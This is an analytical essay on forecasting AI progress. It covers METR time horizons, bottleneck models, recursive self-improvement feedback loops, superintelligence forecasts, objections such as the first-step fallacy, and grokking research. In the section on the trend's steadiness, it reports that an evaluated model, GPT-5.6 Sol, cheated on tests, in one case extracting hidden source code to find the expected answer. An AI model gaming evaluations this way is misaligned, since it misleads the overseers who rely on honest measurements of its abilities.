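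Uneven difficulty also makes leaps less sudden. With a κ of 0.48, the horizon must double more than six times, instead of three, for average success on tasks of a given length to rise from 8 to 73 percent. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over two years. Success on a single kind of job can still rise faster than this average.

### Tasks that limit the total

Small gains in reliability can matter a great deal when they compound over many steps, but bottlenecks can limit the effect of even a huge improvement. By Amdahl's law, if AI does half of a job instantly and the other half takes as long as before, output only doubles.

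AI can take over work at a steady pace and still have most of its effect at the end. Suppose it takes over another tenth of a job every year and does its share instantly. After five years, people produce twice as much as at the start. After nine years, they produce ten times as much, so output grows fivefold in the last four of those years. In the tenth year, AI takes over the last human task, so human time no longer limits output.

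In practice, AI takes time to work, and even a job with no human tasks left has to wait for computing, materials, experiments or permission. These delays set a new limit on the total speedup, and people may not discover how low it is until human work no longer holds the job back.

A stricter model concerns quality instead of time. The economist Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Output depends on the product of the quality of all the tasks:

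output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each task's quality, q, runs from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (perfect work). If AI does nine out of ten tasks at 0.99 and the last at 0.2, the product of the ten scores is 0.18. Raising the last task to 0.99 lifts the product to 0.90, about five times as much. The system would have scored almost perfectly both before and after on a benchmark that covered only the other nine tasks.

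If AI does nine of a job's ten tasks well and a person can do the tenth, the AI is useful right away, and the person's time becomes the bottleneck. Much of the programming at Anthropic in 2026 works this way, with engineers setting goals and reviewing what Claude writes. O-ring effects, in which failure at one task can wipe out the value of the others, are strongest where nobody can easily step in, as in a driverless car.

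How tight the bottleneck is depends on how well more of one kind of work can replace another. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note for METR (2026), tried to infer this from the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic had reported. He supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and compared different assumptions:

- With a strict bottleneck, each piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if code took no time, researchers could only move their coding hours to the other work and double both. Code output could not rise eightfold unless much of the new code was of no use.
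- With a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one in economics, research output is the square root of code times the square root of other work. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.
- If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Kwa's figures could be too low, because he assumed that AI helped only with code. They could also be too high, because AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. He noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Still, the calculation shows that a researcher could produce eight times as much code and get less than three times as much done, even if the quality of the code did not drop.

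Asking researchers how much faster they work won't settle the matter. In a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value because people do extra tasks when AI makes those tasks quick, including some that weren't worth doing before. METR thought speed measures probably overstate the value AI adds to research, although they can also miss more valuable work that AI makes possible.

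### When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI research differs from most work because the AI it produces can help with further research. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. "We are not there yet," it wrote in June 2026. But the feedback starts much earlier, as soon as AI helps its developers at all.

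Whether the loop sustains itself depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Let a be the percentage by which research speeds up when AI gets 1 percent better. Let b be the percentage by which AI gets better when the total amount of research grows by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is

r = a × b

A 1 percent improvement from outside the loop, such as a clever idea from a person, then leads to a further improvement of r percent, which leads to another of r² percent, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

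1 / (1 − r) percent

The loop doubles the original improvement at r = 0.5 and multiplies it by five at r = 0.8. At 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the sum has no limit. When r is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning AI progress would keep getting faster even if people and chips contributed no more than they do now.

When r is below 1, the loop still speeds up progress. If growing numbers of people and chips would improve AI at a steady rate on their own, the loop eventually multiplies that rate by the same factor, 1 / (1 − r). So AI could permanently double the pace of AI research without starting a runaway process.

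The product of elasticities comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models several loops at once. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September, from a rough calculation with existing data, that the loops were not strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They also distinguished narrow from broad ability. AI could get very good at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at the wider range of tasks that people pay for, in which case even a powerful loop would do little more than raise test scores.

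The two elasticities are hard to measure and can change. The first, a, should rise as AI takes over more tasks, for the same reason that the last few tasks in a job matter most. The second, b, should fall if ideas get harder to find. Each round also takes time because companies have to train a new model before it can help with the next, so an r slightly above 1 could mean gradual acceleration over years.

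Thousands of AI researchers working in parallel may not remove that delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway process even after AI has taken over research. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand copies of a researcher can't finish the series a thousand times sooner.

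### AI's part in AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index that measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. But the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

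An index can grow more than 26-fold in six months while the speed of research changes only modestly. Even if Claude had done its 26 percent of the work instantly, with the rest unchanged, the whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

Technology writer Ramez Naam was more skeptical that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He thought OpenAI's models were making no progress on real research tasks from inside the company. If he is right, *a* is small where it matters most, and rising benchmark scores are poor evidence of a strong loop.

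In the same month, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote a paper that pointed to tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That forecast is about the length of projects and doesn't address whether AI would choose good ones or how much faster the field as a whole would move.

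The best evidence so far is from an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, the results of which METR published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main evidence in the public report is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

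METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers, not by doing research alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

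METR's answer differs from Anthropic's September finding partly because METR had newer data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the data included three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thought one could still argue from the public models alone that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model in spring 2026, and that the pace had not changed lastingly. The unreleased models make that argument much harder. Anthropic's estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in the documents for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in those for Haiku 5.5.

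There are still good reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in anything else. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and part of that period served as the baseline. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the public report. McCandlish said some of it was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. But METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

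In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. The estimate may also be closer to a doubling of Anthropic's overall pace of progress than it looks. If AI made just over half of the work behind that progress 12 times as fast, and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would go twice as fast.

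METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

A doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself. If AI caused all the acceleration and the pace has settled at its new level, a doubling implies r = 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times implies an r of 0.2 to 0.7. These values are all below 1, in line with what Cunningham and colleagues calculated. However, a loop stronger than 1 would also pass through a doubling as it accelerated, and nobody knows yet whether the pace has settled. Evidence for a loop above 1 would be much stronger if Anthropic's index rose three or four times as fast as the old rate during 2027, without a matching rise in people and chips.

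The report changed minds. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. By November, he was extrapolating from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company told investors it might reach imminently.

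### Superintelligence within a year

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if AI development did not slow down (Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have little chance of controlling. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

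Several other statements from that autumn sound similar but make different claims:

| Who | What they said | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind (October) | Superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away | AI's results in mathematics |
| Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta (November) | "Superintelligence is arriving", with no date | The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and progress in coding and cybersecurity |
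| Geoffrey Hinton (November) | Congress has "maybe a year" left to act | His view of the danger from AI |

NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reported Turner's forecast, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported Hinton's. Hinton's date was a deadline for legislation, and it may fall well before the event the law is meant to prevent. Wang said that what people do over the next year will have great consequences, but that isn't a date for superintelligence either. The headline of Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) was that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", where "may" could mean one chance in three or one in fifty.

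Wang argued that the remaining gaps for AI "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Even if he is right, those gaps could take a long time to close. If a laboratory result takes three months, even a brilliant system has to wait for it. Mathematicians were also still checking the proof when he wrote.

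Christiano's forecast is better than most of its kind because he gave a probability and a condition. He put the chance at one in three, so if 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will count only slightly against him. If the chance stayed the same every year, the median wait would be 1.7 years. The forecast won't apply if companies slow down. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he also said that no quantitative model or reference class could give the probability of an AI takeover, a related event, and that any figure was a subjective opinion.

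He said two recent developments had changed his mind: AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and evidence from Anthropic and METR that progress had roughly doubled in speed. These gave him a good reason to move his date. He also said his most obvious past mistake had been to expect slower progress, the opposite of Musk's mistake.

But a doubled pace won't produce superintelligence within a year unless superintelligence is already fairly close. Suppose Anthropic now improves its models at twice the old rate, and the rate doubles again over the next twelve months. That year would bring just under three years of progress at the old rate. Greenblatt told Patel in August that a little over three years separated GPT-4 from Mythos 5. Another gain of that size would be enormous, but it might or might not produce AI that beats people at almost everything. Greenblatt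 discussed four or five years of progress in one, and Christiano discussed ten. Ten would require an average pace five times the doubled one, so the loop would have to get much stronger within months.

Both of Christiano's developments also involve work whose answers are fairly easy to check, such as mathematical proofs and the well-specified tasks in Anthropic's index. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, this is good evidence of narrow ability and weaker evidence of broad ability. Turner thought AI was already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics, but also called its abilities "spiky" and said it still fell short in common sense.

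## Whether steady progress shows that a breakthrough is near

In the weeks after METR published its report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her alongside Kokotajlo, who now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Christiano, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. It added that even most people who fear such extreme risks think they are a few years away rather than a few months.

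Forecasts like Cotra's start from measurements, and the reasoning behind them has four premises:

- Measured ability has risen on a steady trend.
- The trend will continue.
- If it continues, it will reach a certain level by a certain date.
- AI at that level would transform society.

The evidence for the measured trend is good, but it gets thinner further down the list.

### How steady the trend has been

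METR's time horizons are the usual evidence for the trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of one hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time depends on which models the trend line includes:

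| Models released since | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days (older task set) | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | None given | 17 times |

Growth has been steady in that the horizon keeps doubling, but the doublings seem to have become faster. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the older set and 131 days on the newer one.

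The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. On 3 March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source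 code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated such attempts that the estimate was of little use.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the trend's slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would shift a forecast date by about five months. The slope would change if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

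On 20 November METR published results from a new task set that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can mark, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

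Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has also risen steadily, by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The pace of Epoch's index has changed too. Epoch found that the best scores grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

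Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* connects the two measures with a rule of thumb. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch's index went with one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. These rates agree well with METR's own figures, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the rule itself comes from METR's horizons.

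### Whether the trend will continue

People who extended the trend in early 2026 were, if anything, too cautious. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. She put the chance of more than 40 hours at one in five. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ten METR staff made similar forecasts in an informal poll, giving an average chance of 29 percent that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the result was at the top of Cotra's range.

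This is one successful test over one year, and it doesn't rule out an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential early on and then levels off. METR doesn't fit such a curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without that sign, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve would flatten. So growth could stop soon after the last measurement even if every measurement so far fit an exponential perfectly.

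The best argument that progress will slow is that the recent gains came from a method that uses computing inefficiently. Since late 2024, companies have improved models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from published charts that a gain that needs 100 times as much computing when a model thinks for longer needs about 10,000 times as much when it comes from reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Once it is a large part, each further tenfold increase multiplies the total cost. On this view, the faster doubling since 2024 was temporary, and the older doubling time of about 196 days is a better guide to the future.

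METR's November results don't show that slowdown yet, but they don't refute Ord either. His argument depends on when companies run out of cheap increases, and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for each kind of training.

Computing and electricity set a later limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that electricity and chip production would allow training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. That limit would hardly affect a forecast for 2027, but it matters for forecasts that extend the trend well into the 2030s. If the horizon grows as a fixed power of the computing used in training, halving the growth rate of computing would double the horizon's doubling time, from four months to eight.

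Spending can't keep growing at its fastest rates for long either. The median OpenAI researcher used about $1,500 worth of AI agents a day in September 2026 and $2,400 in October, at the prices outside customers pay. If that monthly growth continued, the daily bill would exceed $650,000 per researcher a year later. Nobody expects this, so anyone extending a steep trend needs to explain where the money would come from. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, progress depends more on investors' money than METR suggests when it attributes the acceleration to AI.

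Marcus goes further and argues that no one should expect the trend to continue. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he compared the laws that relate computing to performance with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He said that both are empirical regularities and that Moore's Law ran out. He cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that progress was already fading. He is right that no law of nature guarantees the trend, but progress did not fade in the year after the lecture, when the time horizon kept doubling at least as fast as before.

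Growth could also speed up if AI helps to build its successors. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labor useless, although a shortage could still slow progress later.

Acceleration has little effect over the first few doublings, but its effect grows large over many. Suppose the next doubling takes 122 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Three or four doublings then take about a year, only a month or two less than at a constant rate. But all future doublings together take 122 / 0.1 = 1,220 days, so the horizon becomes infinite after about 40 months. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the speed-up never ends, and four or five noisy doublings are far too few to confirm that.

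### From two working days to a working month

The date at which a trend reaches a level follows from a short formula:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the most that METR's older set could measure reliably, the horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. That would take 10 months at 89 days per doubling, 14 months at 122 days (four months), and 22 months at 196 days. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the horizon would reach a month in March 2027, June 2027 or March 2028.

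The target makes at least as much difference as the rate. This table gives the wait in months:

| Target | Starting level | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 122 days each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work, 50% success | 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| A month of work, 80% success | 4 hours | 5.4 | 16 | 22 | 35 |
| A year of work, 50% success | 16 hours | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 45 |
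| A month of OpenAI's own research work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 9.3 | 27 | 37 | 60 |

The 4 hours in the second row is Naam's figure for the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview. The 16 minutes in the last row is his estimate of the 80 percent horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI in autumn 2026, so the waits in that row start about half a year later than the others.

A forecaster can get a wait as short as 10 months or as long as five years by choosing the top left or bottom right corner of the table. Both forecasts extend a steady exponential trend, and both are arithmetically correct. Estimates of the speed of progress differ by a factor of about two, but making AI reliable on ordinary work takes nearly three times as many doublings as getting it to succeed half the time on a test.

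The starting level is uncertain as well. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year's progress at four months per doubling. If the newer figure of 40 hours for Astra is right, a month is only two doublings away. That would take about seven months at the reported rate, which points to the spring of 2027, counting from Astra's release in September. It is reasonable to expect AI that completes month-long test tasks half the time to arrive in 2027 or early 2028, but the measurements are not precise enough to predict a particular quarter.

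### Whether that level would be enough

A horizon of a month would not mean that AI can replace an employee for a month. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone who knows the code base may finish the same task much sooner. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, and its test tasks are tidier than most of that work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found much lower performance on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

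A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer might therefore find that a model reliably does some kinds of month-long job but fails at others no matter how many times it tries.

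Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is very large. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI to calculate agents' time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The horizons predicted from Epoch's index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that the real horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

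Part of this gap comes from how METR measures human time. Naam says an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, and dividing by ten would leave gaps of only three to four times. The slow growth is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability does. OpenAI warned that its employees may have changed the mix of tasks.

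The same OpenAI data also show clear progress. Between March and the newest figures, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. But success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

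The models' main weakness seems to be judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told Newsroom America that he wasn't surprised by this. OpenAI researchers said that people had contributed most of the key ideas behind the company's newest models and were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue. One of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

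A capability level can still be worth watching even if reaching it isn't enough for transformation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should revise that assumption once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A forecaster using the trend this way only has to show that a month-long horizon would make it surprising for AGI to be decades away, not that the horizon itself would transform anything.

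### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The oldest objection to the argument is that it commits the first-step fallacy. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, warned in the 1960s that the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well. Dreyfus took up the idea, and in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) he credited his brother Stuart with the best-known version, which compares the argument to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

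The comparison is useful because the monkey's measurements are accurate. Height above the ground is a real quantity, each climb may set a record, and the moon is further up. The mistake is to assume that the monkey can cover the rest of the distance the same way it climbed the first ten meters. No amount of climbing data would reveal this mistake, because every record before the treetop fits the trend.

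Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, restated the objection for modern systems in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any advance on a narrow task is a step toward AGI. She points out that people greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, and later language models, as such steps. She thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing.

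A good reply is that modern progress is much broader than the progress Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus criticized. A chess program could only play chess, whereas a single model today writes software, proves theorems and reads contracts, and its scores in these fields have risen together. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, although the absolute horizons differ. Time horizons also measure something closer to the goal. Climbing a tree brings no one closer to building a rocket, but an agent that finishes longer and longer pieces of real work is getting closer to being able to do a job, provided that the test tasks resemble the job.

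The objection still has some force when applied to that condition. Scores have risen fastest in fields where a computer can check the answers, which suits both reinforcement learning and automatic marking. So progress looks broad partly because many kinds of task can be checked this way. If choosing a research question or noticing a bad plan needs something different, rising scores on all those tasks may not bring AI closer to doing either.

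Second Thoughts explains how rapid progress can leave the goal almost as far away as before. People discover the full size of some problems only as they solve them. A self-driving car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to meet fire crews, and few engineers foresaw that people would put traffic cones on the hood to confuse the car. One car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Likewise, each cancer treatment exposed another difficulty, such as tumors that mutate.

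If each unit of finished work reveals u units of new work and the team works at a constant pace, the known remaining work shrinks at only 1 − u times that pace, and the forecast date moves later with a slip rate of u. At u = 0.5, the project takes twice as long as it first appeared. At u = 1, the team makes steady progress but the wait never shrinks. This would explain Musk's constant five-month wait for self-driving cars better than the planning fallacy does. However, the essay used driverless taxis in 2023 as an example of a technology that was still not ready, and Waymo has since made them an ordinary service in several cities. New difficulties do eventually stop appearing, but nobody knows u for AGI.

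### Marcus's and LeCun's objections

Marcus thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system, so their progress is a poor measure of how close AGI is. He argued in 1998 that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data, and he still sees such failures, including image models that draw five hands when asked for three. He thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that a single method of predicting sequences can reproduce only some of them. He said he had heard for a quarter of a century that the problem would be solved "next year with a little bit more data".

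Marcus's favorite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins. That makes it harder to use his argument to dismiss *transformative* AI, which by Karnofsky's definition need not be general. Even if Marcus is right that language models won't become AGI, specialized systems could still be transformative.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects that text alone is too poor a source of knowledge. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. He thinks AI needs an internal model of the physical world to predict the results of its actions. But his estimate counts raw data, most of which is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth become intelligent without visual data. The estimate therefore shows that children learn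 differently from language models, but not that a system must learn as children do.

LeCun has also argued that long answers must almost always drift away from a correct one, because a model can go wrong at each token. Time horizons are direct evidence against this. Agents now work through thousands of steps and complete tasks that take people days, which they could not do if they never recovered from mistakes. The evidence fits his point about the physical world better, since the longest horizons are in software, and robots remain far behind.

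Both men would make their objections much stronger by naming a task they expect no language model to do by a given date. Marcus has done this with his ten challenges, and the judgment tasks in METR's new set could serve the same purpose. If models make no progress on those tasks for two years while their scores on checkable work keep doubling, that would be good evidence for the tree analogy. If their judgment scores start to rise at the same pace, it will be hard to argue that language models lack a necessary ingredient.

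### Tests that models passed without the expected effect

Researchers have often chosen a test because passing it seemed to require general intelligence, only for a system without general intelligence to pass. Chess is the classic case. Second Thoughts adds the Advanced Placement biology exam for American high-school students. Around 2018, nearly anyone would have said that a top score required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 got a top score in 2023, apparently by combining shallow reasoning with enormous knowledge.

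In 2019, after models had beaten a set of language tests called GLUE in about a year, researchers released SuperGLUE, a successor meant to stay hard for years. Models passed the human score on it by early 2021, but few people outside the field noticed. The public began to use language models in large numbers only when ChatGPT appeared almost two years later. ChatGPT's success owed a lot to training in how to follow instructions and to a free, simple website, neither of which SuperGLUE measured.

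In 2016 Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The next year, researchers at Stanford reported that their system CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. Demand for radiologists has grown since. Reading one kind of image for one disease is a small part of their job, which also includes examining unusual cases, talking to other doctors and taking legal responsibility.

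On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from unprecedented to nearly perfect, depending on the harness. Brockman said that in a couple of years people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time". ARC Prize had already said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, because its closed and predictable puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

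These cases show that a forecaster should not expect a particular benchmark to mark the moment of transformation. Benchmark progress can still reflect meaningful improvement. The gains in language ability that raised SuperGLUE scores later led to ChatGPT, which descended from models that passed the test. In each case the effect came later than the score or from a different source, and no one could have predicted the length of the delay from the test.

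### Whether a leap gives warning

The argument so far assumes that a leap would follow the trend. If a leap can come without any sign in the scores, steady progress doesn't show whether one is near or far. Experiments on small neural networks provide the clearest evidence on whether this can happen.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. In the most dramatic run, a network trained on half of its table answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000, its answers on that half were nearly perfect too. Someone who had stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

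Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They found that their network, which learned to add modulo 113, turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations. This let them measure how much of the method was present at each point in training. The network memorized the training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method, while its score on new examples stayed poor. The score jumped only after that, as the network discarded what it had memorized.

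Barak, Edelman and colleagues found the same kind of preparation in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Their networks had to learn which few bits in a long string determined the answer, which depended on whether the number of ones among those bits was odd or even. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. Mathematical analysis and measurements of the networks' weights showed that the networks built up the solution gradually rather than finding it by chance. Each training step slightly strengthened the connections to the relevant bits, long before this affected any answer.

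In all these networks, the sudden improvement had a gradual cause, but observers could see it only with the right measurement. Nanda and colleagues could design their measurement only because they already understood the finished solution. Nobody understands how a network capable of AGI would work internally, so nobody knows what to measure.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined saved copies of a larger language model, with seven billion parameters. The model learned to generalize from different groups of data at different times, and the routes that data took through it became more orderly even after its training error had levelled off. Another possible internal sign is the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues reported in the Pythia models. But those patterns formed at about the same time as new abilities appeared, so they are more useful for explaining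 the jumps than for predicting them.

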